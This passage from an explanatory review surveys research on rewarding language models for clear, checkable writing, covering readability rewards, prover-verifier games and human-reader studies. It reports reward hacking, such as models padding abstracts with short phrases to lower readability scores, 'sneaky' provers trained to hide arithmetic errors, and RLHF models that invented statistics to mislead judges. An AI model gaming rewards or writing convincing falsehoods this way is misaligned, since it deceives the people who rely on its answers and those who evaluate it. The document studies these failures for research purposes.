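The weight of 0.45 also overstates the importance of coherence. Coherence ratings vary about half as much as helpfulness and correctness ratings, so a typical difference in coherence changes the combined reward by about 0.3, compared with 0.8 for helpfulness and 1.0 for correctness. An answer that gains one point on both helpfulness and correctness can lose three points on coherence and still earn a higher reward.

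The researchers chose these weights because this combination best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench. That makes the choice less arbitrary, but it also means the weight given to coherence depends on a benchmark that wasn't designed to measure how well people understand an answer.

Leaving verbosity out of the reward seems to have helped with length. The researchers had a model write ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts. They trained one copy with DPO, pairing the answers with the highest and lowest combined reward for each prompt, and another with reinforcement learning on the same reward. Average length stayed close to the starting model's 1,514 characters, at 1,492 and 1,497 respectively. By contrast, RLHF on WebGPT more than doubled average length in experiments by Singhal and colleagues. The studies differ in too many ways to credit the separate ratings alone, but training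 a reward model to predict verbosity separately should make it less likely to score verbosity as quality.

For the new version of SteerLM, the team requested a middle score of 2 for both complexity and verbosity, instead of 4, because the answers were better. They judged the answers with automatic benchmarks and GPT-4, so this is also evidence about approval rather than comprehension.

Later researchers have aimed for even less verbosity. *ORBIT* (2026) describes a way to adjust a model's internal activity while it writes, without further training, and uses it to make answers more helpful, more coherent and less verbose at the same time.

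Vague scales are probably one reason for the low agreement on coherence. Wu and colleagues found that raters agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better overall, which they attribute to the errors' more concrete definitions. A checklist could apply the same idea to clarity, with items such as whether an answer explains each technical term when it first appears. A human or model judge would answer yes or no to each item, and the reward would be the weighted share of items passed.

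The compressed note about the shop would fail that item. But if the item were one of ten with equal weight, a note that passed the other nine would still earn 0.9, the same score as a clear answer that missed one minor fact. A model could also pass the item by defining words everyone knows, so the wording and weight of each item would need testing on readers.

### What a readability formula pays for

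Computing a readability score is almost free, needs no raters and always gives the same result for the same text. Those are attractive properties in a reward. The Flesch–Kincaid formula is

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Consider this sentence about the slow shop, which has 12 words and 18 syllables:

> The retry guard had a defect, so price requests flooded the database.

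The formula puts it at grade 6.8. Replacing the comma with a full stop gives two sentences of six words:

> The retry guard had a defect. So price requests flooded the database.

The grade falls to about 4.5, although the manager knows no more than before about what a retry guard is. Now suppose the writer explains the term:

> The retry guard, which stops the service after three failed tries, had a defect, so price requests flooded the database.

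This version has 20 words and 28 syllables, and its grade rises to 8.7. Its words are shorter on average, but the longer sentence outweighs that. A model rewarded for a lower grade would learn to insert the full stop and leave out the explanation.

The formula doesn't rule out good explanations, because the writer could put the explanation in its own sentence and avoid most of the penalty. But a short sentence made of short words earns the same reward whether or not it tells the reader anything.

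Readability formulas can still be useful for text written without the score in mind, where long sentences often come with difficult ideas and specialist vocabulary. Training breaks this connection because the model can adjust sentence length without changing anything else, which is the same problem as over-optimising a learned reward.

### Plainer answers for patients

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, tried to make medical answers easier for patients to read. They assembled 533 expert-reviewed questions with reference answers from public health sources, such as how to quit smoking and why people call high blood pressure a silent killer. They used another 36,000 questions, without answers, for training.

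They measured reading level with the Flesch–Kincaid formula and jargon as the share of words that appear in a list of 2,058 medical terms. To check accuracy, they gave each answer to GPT-4o-mini as a reference text and had it answer a multiple-choice question, which they had revised so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. This check shows whether the answer contains the information, but not whether a patient would find it, since GPT-4o-mini has no trouble with medical vocabulary.

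The researchers first asked 25 existing models to write at a grade 6 reading level without medical terms. The models' average grade levels on the four types of question ranged from 2.8 to 9.4. Answers with short words and sentences didn't have to leave out the information needed for the test. On requests for advice, o4-mini wrote at grade 3.1 and its answers supported the right choice about 81% of the time, which matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score at grade 9.0. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote at grade 2.8 but scored only 62%.

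Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models with the reward

reward = −(α × |grade − 6| + β × jargon + γ × triviality)

The constants α, β and γ set how much each part counts, and triviality is 1 for an answer without substance and 0 otherwise. Aiming for grade 6 is better than rewarding ever lower grades, because cutting sentences no longer raises the reward once the text reaches the target. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In a second version, the researchers directed the reward towards the medical terms themselves, much as Wu and colleagues had directed it towards faulty sentences.

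The second version reduced the grade by 41% on average and the share of medical terms by 73%. It also tended to reduce accuracy, most of all on requests for advice and facts. For example, when asked about drugs for high cholesterol, the trained model still named statins but covered the other classes in one sentence that didn't distinguish them. The answer would be easy to read but of little use to a patient taking one of those other drugs.

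Qiu and colleagues present this as a difficult trade-off between readability and accuracy. Their reward may exaggerate the trade-off because, apart from the penalty for trivial answers, it doesn't depend on whether the content is correct or complete. Training therefore doesn't encourage the model to keep the other drugs. Adding the multiple-choice check to the reward would test more directly whether the two aims conflict.

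The jargon measure has a gap similar to the grade formula's. It counts a medical term even if the answer explains it, so the model scores better by avoiding the term. That suits a patient who only wants the general idea, but someone who has to discuss a prescription with a pharmacist needs to learn the term. The evaluation included no patients or other lay readers, so the experiment can't show which effect matters more.

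### Simpler scientific abstracts

In *Improving scholarship accessibility with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Clark and colleagues (2025) encountered the weakness of readability formulas while training a model to rewrite scientific abstracts for the public. They started with a version of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, that had already learned to imitate the plain-language summaries published with papers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. These summaries have somewhat shorter sentences than the abstracts, but their vocabulary is just as hard.

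The researchers first tried the Automated Readability Index as the reward. It resembles Flesch–Kincaid but counts letters instead of syllables. Training was unstable, and the model mostly learned to shorten its sentences while keeping the technical terms. They then separated the two things that the formula adds together:

reward = 4 × (average word commonness − 10) − 0.2 × words per sentence

A word's commonness is the natural logarithm of how often it appears per billion words of the English Wikipedia. "Big" scores 11.8 and "colossal" 7.3, so "big" appears about 90 times as often. With these weights, raising the average commonness by 0.1 increases the reward as much as shortening the average sentence by two words.

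| | Readability index (school grade) | Flesch–Kincaid grade | Words per sentence | Word commonness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 18.9 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 12.0 |
| Imitation only | 15.5 | 16.5 | 20.6 | 11.9 |
| Readability index as reward | 12.6 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 12.0 |
| Commonness and sentence length as reward | 12.5 | 14.0 | 17.7 | 12.4 |

The last two models get almost the same readability grade for different reasons. One shortened its sentences but kept its vocabulary, while the other also used words about 1.6 times as common as the imitation model's. If specialist terms are the main obstacle for a reader, the second model should help more, but the readability index doesn't reflect that difference.

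The researchers report a drop of about six school grades on the readability index, from postgraduate to high-school level. Imitation accounts for more than half of that drop. The drop is about five grades by Flesch–Kincaid, which still places the best model's text at college level.

As training went on, the models increasingly ended their abstracts with phrases such as "(show more)" and "All rights reserved", a shortcut that lowers the score because the phrases are short. After a period of stability, readability scores also began to change rapidly at the expense of language quality and meaning, so the researchers kept the version saved just before that happened. When they raised the weight on sentence length from 0.2 to 0.5, training collapsed after a few hundred steps.

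To check whether the rewrites kept their meaning, the researchers used an automatic measure of similarity to the human-written summaries, and the scores barely changed. They also read ten of each model's rewrites and found no invented claims, although versions trained for too long sometimes made things up. Ten abstracts are too few to rule out occasional errors, and the researchers were not the intended readers, who were young people and adults without degrees.

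Common words don't guarantee an easy text either, because a word like "red" can have a specialist meaning, as in "verified red".

### Matching human simplifications

Another option is to reward a model for simplifying a text as a person did. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, again with GRPO. Their data came from ASSET, a collection of 2,000 English sentences with ten human simplifications of each. They machine-translated it into Catalan and Spanish and trained a separate copy of the model on each language.

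The main part of their reward was SARI, which compares the words that the model kept, added and deleted with those in a human simplification. Like a readability formula, SARI had a loophole. The untrained model often failed to stop after its simplified sentence, and the extra text tended to raise its SARI score because some of the words happened to match. The researchers therefore used

reward = max(0, SARI / 100 − copy penalty) × length penalty

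The copy penalty is 0.5 if the model repeats the original sentence when it should have changed it. The length penalty is 1, meaning no reduction, for up to five words more than the human version. Beyond that it is

exp(−4 × extra words / words in the human version)

If the human version has 20 words, an output of 25 words keeps its full reward, one of 26 keeps 30%, and one of 30 keeps about 14%. Almost half of the outputs were long enough to lose reward early in training, but no more than 5% were later. This penalty is gentler than the one in Clark, Martin and Mahowald's experiment, which lowered the reward for every extra token, so it doesn't reward the model for shortening a sentence that is already within the limit.

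The researchers tested all three copies on Catalan. On sentences from ASSET, scores rose from 47.8 to about 50, but the same original sentence could appear in both the training and test data. The better test used 304 Catalan sentences that experts had simplified. On that test, the copy trained on English improved from 43.3 to 44.5, while the copies trained on Catalan and Spanish did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that translation may have altered how simple the examples were.

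An improvement of 1.2 points is small, and it is in the same measure that the reward used. The researchers acknowledge that SARI doesn't correlate well with human judgements. They didn't measure accuracy or preservation of meaning separately, or test the model with the people they hope to help, such as second-language learners and people with cognitive disabilities.

The set-up also discourages explanation. The researchers tried to remove expert simplifications that added explanatory content, because they wanted to study the rewriting of single sentences. Even without that filtering, the length penalty would have removed most of a model's reward if it inserted a definition of more than a few words. A shorter sentence may be enough for a reader who struggles with the grammar, but a reader who doesn't know what a term means needs an explanation.

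## Training experiments that use a weaker reader as judge

Testing human readers is too expensive for most training, so some researchers have used a weaker language model as the reader instead. They reward text that helps the weaker model check a solution or answer a question.

### A large prover and a small verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a small model, the verifier, could check. Both models came from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the prover's pretraining had taken about a thousand times as much computation as the verifier's.

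The researchers took a standard collection of word problems and added 100,000 more generated by ChatGPT. Each problem has a known answer, so a program can check the prover's final answer. The researchers used half of the problems for the prover and half for the verifier.

In this work, a solution is legible to the verifier if the verifier accepts it when it is correct and rejects similar solutions that are wrong. A verifier that accepted everything would accept every correct solution, but its approval would not help distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. So the prover also has to produce wrong solutions for the verifier to train on. The prover is a single network that is instructed to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. It earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role.

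Training goes in rounds, each with two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each. They come from the starting prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains against this verifier in both roles, typically until its sneaky wrong solutions score as high as its helpful correct ones.

Both models then go back to their starting weights, and only the collected solutions carry over. The next verifier trains on the tricks that beat the last one, so the prover has to find new ones.

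The verifier is much like an ordinary reward model. It learns from pairs of solutions with the Bradley–Terry formula, except that the answer key decides which solution wins instead of a rater. To reward the prover, the researchers take several solutions to the same problem and subtract their average verifier score from each one. A solution with a below-average score always gets −1. A solution with an above-average score gets the difference as a reward if it suits the role, and as a penalty if it doesn't. Here is an invented example with four solutions:

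| Solution | Score relative to the average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and very convincing | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and very unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that the verifier scores low is penalized more than a wrong one that it scores fairly high. A version of the reward that put correctness first worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that, in that version, helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style and learned little about mathematics. With the reward in the table, a very small model could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but performed close to chance in the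 last.

The sneaky solutions got better as a result. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes. In a later one, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. The solution adds the areas correctly, explains why they have to buy whole gallons and splits the bill in half. But it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75. The wording doesn't reveal the error, so the verifier has to check the division.

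Kirchner and colleagues also prove that the game works in an ideal case, where the verifier commits to its judgements first and the prover always finds the best reply. In this case, neither can gain by changing strategy if and only if the helpful prover is always right and convincing and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. The proof does not extend to real networks or to people.

### The test with people

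The researchers first trained the prover without a verifier, rewarding only correct final answers. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had a similar problem.

The researchers measured legibility by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was valid. The contractors couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper, and were told to ignore clumsy language and focus on the mathematics. Half the solutions they saw were correct. They received no feedback on their performance and worked for at most four hours each, which limited learning and tiredness. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance. The study collected 15,983 judgements.

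When the prover was trained only for correctness, people judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a short summary of the work, people made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems the prover often got wrong, where readers most need to be able to check the solution. Other experiments with human readers have found a similar problem after ordinary RLHF.

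The time limit makes this partly a test of length. Someone with 45 seconds may not finish reading a solution that solves the problem three times, even if each attempt is clear, and might do much better with ten minutes. But many real readers are also in a hurry, and length can't be the only problem if the late solutions were unintelligible.

Training with the verifier avoided most of this damage. Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's but no easier, so the method seems to have preserved legibility rather than improved it. The starting model had learned from human-written derivations, which set a fairly high standard.

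OpenAI's summary shows the effect on a problem about three people's ages. The starting model gives two terse lines. The first begins "It follows that Shawna is currently" and gives her age as nine, and the second gives her father's age. After five rounds, the helpful prover restates each fact before using it and describes each calculation before doing it. This solution is longer, but a reader can check every line against the question.

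There is less evidence that the sneaky solutions fool people. Contractors got worse at judging them from round to round, but this result comes from a ten-person pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have got tired of the task.

The pilot also tested a version without roles, in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. This is close to RLHF, with the verifier as the reward model. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but people judged the solutions no more accurately in later rounds than in earlier ones. If that result holds up, training a prover to satisfy a small reader isn't enough to help people judge its solutions, and much of the benefit comes from the answer key and the sneaky role.

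### The legibility tax

The legible prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the legible prover and 80% for the other. According to OpenAI's summary, the legible prover improved half as much as the one trained only for correctness, which would put the starting model at roughly 40%.

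A 20-percentage-point loss in accuracy would be hard to accept in a commercial assistant, but legibility may not require so large a loss. The prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so pressure to write for the verifier could also interfere with solving the problem. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem however it likes and training another to turn the result into a readable explanation. They also admit that they could have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but its text was more legible, though they knew of no principled way to choose when.

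Kim and Lee tried the two-model approach. They trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. The solver and the translator both started from Llama 2 7B Chat, and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B. As in OpenAI's experiment, the translator had a faithful role and a sneaky one. The sneaky translator also received the correct answer, so it could avoid that answer without first solving the problem.

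In the faithful role, the translator gets a reward of −2 if its rewrite changes the solver's final answer or if the verifier scores the rewrite as less convincing than average. Otherwise, the size of the reward is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the average. The reward is positive if the solver was right and negative if the solver was wrong, so the translator is penalized for making a mistake very convincing.

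This set-up required a new definition of legibility. Kirchner and colleagues counted a prover as legible only if its answers were both right and convincing. Kim and Lee instead required the verifier to accept the prover's right answers and reject all its wrong ones. Under this definition, a model can be legible even if it makes mistakes. This is closer to what a reader needs, because an assistant that is sometimes wrong is much safer if people can tell when it is wrong.

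On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right, and the solver and translator together got 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A single prover that Kim and Lee trained with a close copy of OpenAI's method got 22.3% right, and the starting model got 9.6%.

These figures show that the translator preserved accuracy, but not that it removed the tax. A translator that copied the solver's text word for word would have scored 57.0%. To show that legibility no longer reduces accuracy, Kim and Lee would also have to show that the rewrites are easier to check. They didn't test the rewrites on people, and report only that the rewrites became shorter and more structured. They also acknowledge that their single prover may have done so badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its explanation.

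One of the samples gives a reason to doubt that shorter was better. The problem is to find the total number of books a library lent if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the translator's version is padded, with five headed steps, but it includes the sum 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, its version gives 42 books for yesterday and 126 for today, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps in almost the same words but gives the answer as 126.

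Both versions omit the step that separates the right answer from the wrong one, even though the translator was instructed to explain every step. An adult can supply the sum without noticing the gap, but in a harder problem the reader might not be able to do the missing step. One sample can't show how often training removed necessary steps, but this one shows that a small verifier can accept an over-compressed explanation.

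### Whether a weaker model can carry on

Many recent models write out long reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked at whether a weaker model could take over partway through a trace. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic puzzles in the American law school admission test.

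The researchers cut each trace at many points and gave the part before each cut to a weaker model, which could continue for up to 1,024 tokens. The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 1B. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that all 12 of the stronger models had solved. They call the weaker model's average accuracy over all the cuts "first-order transfer utility". For example, if the weaker model were right 20% of the time after a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% at the end, the score over those four cuts would be 55%.

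A trace could do well on this measure by giving the answer in its first line, so the researchers also recorded the point at which the weaker model first got each problem right. Their second measure is the entropy of those points, which shows how widely they are spread. It is 0% if the weaker model always first succeeds at the same point and 100% if its first success is equally likely to come at any of the 50 points on the scale.

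The table ranks the models from 1 (best) to 12 and counts shorter traces as better.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for even progress | Rank for short traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 11 | 7 |
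| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 2 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models help weaker ones least. The two GPT-OSS models fit this conclusion, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate, rank first and third for transfer utility. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, while the overall ranks in the table give only about −0.17. With 12 models, this is weak evidence for a trade-off between being right and being easy to follow.

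The link with length is much clearer, with longer traces helping the weaker model more (a correlation of 0.68). This is partly because the researchers cut traces by percentage. OpenReasoning-32B's traces average 5,716 tokens, so a tenth of one is nearly as long as a whole trace from Gemma-3-12B, which averages 686. Length isn't the whole explanation, because the ranking stayed fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for it, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two rankings. The ranking also held up when they removed everything in each trace from the point where the answer first appeared. But transfer utility doesn't account for the time a person would need to read the extra tokens.

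The researchers also tested whether these traces are easier to check. They asked weak models to flag traces that reached a wrong answer, using both real mistakes and mistakes that a larger model had inserted. In mathematics, the traces a weak model flagged were more often actually wrong when they came from a stronger model that ranked high for transfer utility, with a correlation of about 0.9. On the logic puzzles, the flags were also more reliable, but the weak model did not catch a larger share of the mistakes. On the science questions, no benefit remained after adjusting for length. Roytburg and colleagues think this is because the weak models lacked the scientific knowledge to judge the facts.

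### Why reward models miss it

Roytburg and colleagues scored traces with two reward models trained on preference comparisons and a third that scores each step of a mathematical solution. For individual traces, the correlation between these scores and transfer utility ranged from −0.09 to +0.02, which suggests that these reward models don't already favour legible reasoning and that developers need a separate measure of it.

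The most likely reason is that the reward models never learned to score transfer utility. A preference comparison records which answer somebody chose, not whether a weaker reader could continue from the middle of it. Correct answers tend to win comparisons, so the scores follow correctness. Across models and subjects, the two preference-based scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with transfer utility when the researchers included wrong answers. The correlation shrank to about −0.08 when they kept only the 1,761 problems that every model had solved, so the stronger correlation probably came from accuracy.

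The reward models were also scoring unfamiliar material, because they had been trained mainly on finished answers, and a reasoning trace can contain thousands of tokens of false starts and repeated checks. A reward model might recognise a clear explanation for a user and still give meaningless scores to raw working. The result is a good reason not to rely on these scores to select legible reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about the replies that people read. It is still consistent with the matched pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where reward models failed to learn how strongly people dislike jargon.

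### Rewarding accurate forecasts

A reader can follow every sentence of an answer and still be badly misled if it sounds surer than it should. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to express the right amount of confidence by rewarding what a reader believes afterwards. The model writes a paragraph on a topic. A reader who knows only the paragraph then gets a question and says how likely each possible answer is. The reward is

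reward = log(probability that the reader gave to the correct answer)

The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer, so a paragraph gets a reward of −0.22 if that probability is 80% and −4.61 if it is 1%. This rewards the model for conveying its uncertainty accurately. Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being right and the reader puts all the remaining probability on one alternative. The average reward is −0.61 if the paragraph leads the reader to assign the claim 70%, −0.76 if it leads them to assign 90%, and −1.39 if it leads them to assign 99%.

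Llama 2 7B first wrote many paragraphs about the same topic. Claude 2 then merged them into one and turned their agreement into statements of confidence. For example, if 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, the merged paragraph named it with 90% confidence. The researchers trained Llama to imitate these merged paragraphs and then used reinforcement learning with the reward above. In place of a human reader, a small model listed the answers that a paragraph suggested, and another model estimated the probability that a reader would assign to each.

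The researchers then tested the new model on people and compared it with a model trained only to get facts right. They told readers to ignore anything they already knew about the question. Readers picked the correct answer about equally often, 60.1% of the time with the new model and 59.6% with the other. But the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.116 with the new model and 0.404 with the other. Readers who always felt completely certain and were right 59.6% of the time would also have a gap of 0.404.

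Most of this improvement came before the reinforcement learning. The model trained only to imitate the merged paragraphs already had a gap of 0.163. Reinforcement learning reduced the gap further, but the confidence intervals overlap in the test with human readers. The extra benefit is clearer in a larger test with simulated readers, where the gap fell from 0.166 to 0.108.

The new model's confidence was also more accurate than the factual model's on science questions and biographies, which it hadn't trained on, though the gaps were wider. Its biography of Rory Byrne, a racing car designer, gives 75% confidence that he was a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and 50% that he designed cars for three others. The biography also expresses uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. The factual model's version is smoother but wrongly places him at Williams,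 and a reader would have no reason to suspect the error.

Raters might well prefer the smoother version. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers even though those answers contained fewer. Scoring forecasts avoids this problem because the reward depends on what the reader believes afterward, not on how the answer sounds. But it doesn't reward ease of reading. A paragraph with a percentage in every sentence is tiring, and giving the reader the same information in an easier form would require some other signal.

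### Rating after the consequences

Forecasts show what a reader believes but not whether the belief is useful. *RLHS* (2025) introduces reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before they give feedback. In the slow shop example, a rater might first see what happens when the manager gives the explanation to a programmer. If the programmer starts replacing the database, the rater can mark the explanation down, however convincing it seemed.

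In three tasks where an assistant acts as a consultant, and in experiments with people, training on hindsight feedback produced more useful advice than ordinary RLHF, which relies on immediate feedback. Users remained highly satisfied, and the benefits partly carried over from one task to another. The method directly addresses the problem that raters seldom experience the consequences of the answers they choose.

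Rating an explanation by its simulated outcome still rewards comprehension only indirectly. The manager could do well by repeating "fix the code that counts the tries" to the programmer without understanding any of it. That may be all the manager needs, but then the rating measures whether the advice was good, and a clear explanation raises the rating only if the outcome depends on it. The simulated outcome also has to be realistic. If the simulated programmer always guesses what the manager meant, a confusing explanation doesn't lower the rating. *RLHS* warns that a simple simulation may not capture events that unfold over many stages.

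### Small models as stand-ins for people

OpenAI's main experiment is the best evidence that a small model can stand in for human readers. No person judged legibility during training, yet people found the solutions easier to check as the rounds went on. Band and colleagues also trained with simulated readers and found that human readers' confidence then better matched their accuracy.

But both tasks suit small models unusually well. A small model checks school arithmetic in much the same steps as a person, and both need to see those steps. Reading a percentage off a page is even easier. Band and colleagues justify their simulated reader by arguing that reading "is *not a fundamentally hard task*" and by pointing out that most of their model's statements of confidence are unambiguous. Their argument is sound for "75% confidence" but doesn't apply to "stale-cache retry guard failure", where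 the difficulty is working out the meaning.

The reader also has to be weak to the right degree. OpenAI's method behaved similarly with verifiers pretrained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. Asked for the age of Shawna's father, the prover trained with that verifier repeatedly wrote that it would define some useful concepts, then added up dollar amounts and concluded that somebody had paid $385. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions also became degenerate, and the verifier didn't get harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that badly chosen settings caused these failures, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, or so similar to the prover that the prover can predict its mistakes.

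A small model also has different weaknesses from a person. It may get a division wrong that a careful adult would get right, but its training has included a lot of technical vocabulary. In the medical experiment by Qiu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini could use answers full of terms that many patients would not understand. A model can also read 5,000 tokens without losing interest. Rewarding text for helping such a reader could therefore fill gaps in the arithmetic but leave the jargon in place and make the text longer.

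Roytburg and colleagues found that different weak models produced very similar rankings, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the two main ones. This makes their measure more reliable, but it can't show that people would agree, since small models learn from much the same text and may share the same blind spots. They leave testing with human readers to future work. A developer could check whether a small model is a good substitute for people by giving both the same few hundred explanations and seeing whether they fail on the same ones. Similar average scores wouldn't be enough, because training exploits the individual cases where the two differ.

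### From school mathematics to ordinary prose

OpenAI's method uses answers that a program can recognise, such as those to school mathematics problems, to decide which solutions are helpful and which are sneaky. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less relevant where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect. Most requests to an assistant have no answer key, but for some, a person could write a question about each explanation, such as "Which part of the program needs repair?", and record the right answer.

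Even with a key, prose may not contain what the reader needs to check it. Anyone who redoes the division in the paint problem will find the mistake. But suppose an assistant tells the shop manager, clearly and step by step, that the shop was slow because the database had run out of disk space. The explanation is consistent, yet wrong because of a fact about the shop's computers that the manager can't learn by reading it carefully. The weak models in the study by Roytburg and colleagues seem to have had the same trouble with graduate-level science, where legible reasoning didn't help them find mistakes.

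For factual prose, an explanation would have to point the reader to something outside the text, such as a log file with the time of each failed request. A prover could earn reward for doing this if the verifier could open the file. Without that access, training against a verifier could make matters worse, because the prover would gain by sounding convincing about claims the verifier can't check.

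Mathematics also has a simpler audience. Anyone who can check a sum about gallons of paint either knows what a gallon is or doesn't need to. Explanations of software, medicine or law have readers with very different knowledge, but a single verifier represents only one reader. To train an assistant to write for both a manager and a programmer, a developer would need one verifier that fails on text the manager couldn't follow, another that penalizes text the programmer would find tedious, and a way for the assistant to tell which of them is asking.

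## Experiments with human readers: approval against understanding

The most direct way to study understanding is to give people answers and test what they can do with them. Few researchers have done this with the same model before and after training it to win approval. Most keep the training fixed and vary only the text that people read.

### Training a model to seem right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at appearing to do it well.

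In the reading task, the model received two possible answers to a question about a long passage. It picked one and wrote an argument for it. People then saw the passage, the question, both answers and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most adults would need about 15 minutes to read, so people had to skim and rely partly on the argument.

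In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult exercise. People had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on test cases of their own. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed every test that came with the exercise, 34 on average.

The judges were more capable than many raters. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programming task, they hired 10 students of computing or electronics who knew Python well. They dropped applicants who did badly in a trial round and paid the rest more for correct judgements.

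Wen and colleagues started with models of 7 billion parameters that had learned to imitate human answers, then trained them in three ways. One reading model learned from a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another from one based on Arena votes. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the exercise's two easiest tests and 0 if it didn't. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgements.

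| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. After a model was trained on judged arguments, people were wrong 58.5% of the time about a question with two options, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

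The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. The judges didn't try less hard either. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the training run, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

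### How the wrong answers changed

Before RLHF, the reading model's wrong arguments were often easy to recognize as wrong. One defended the first answer at the start and the second by the end, and others cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments consistently defended one answer, using well-chosen quotations or invented facts. When asked about open-access publishing, the trained model made up precise estimates of how much open access would add to the British and Australian economies. One judge agreed with the wrong answer because of the "statement and statistics".

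These arguments had improved by most standards of good writing. They were consistent and offered support for their claims, which makes prose easier to follow. But the inconsistencies had helped readers notice that something was wrong. Similarly, the crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues missed more factual errors in assertive answers.

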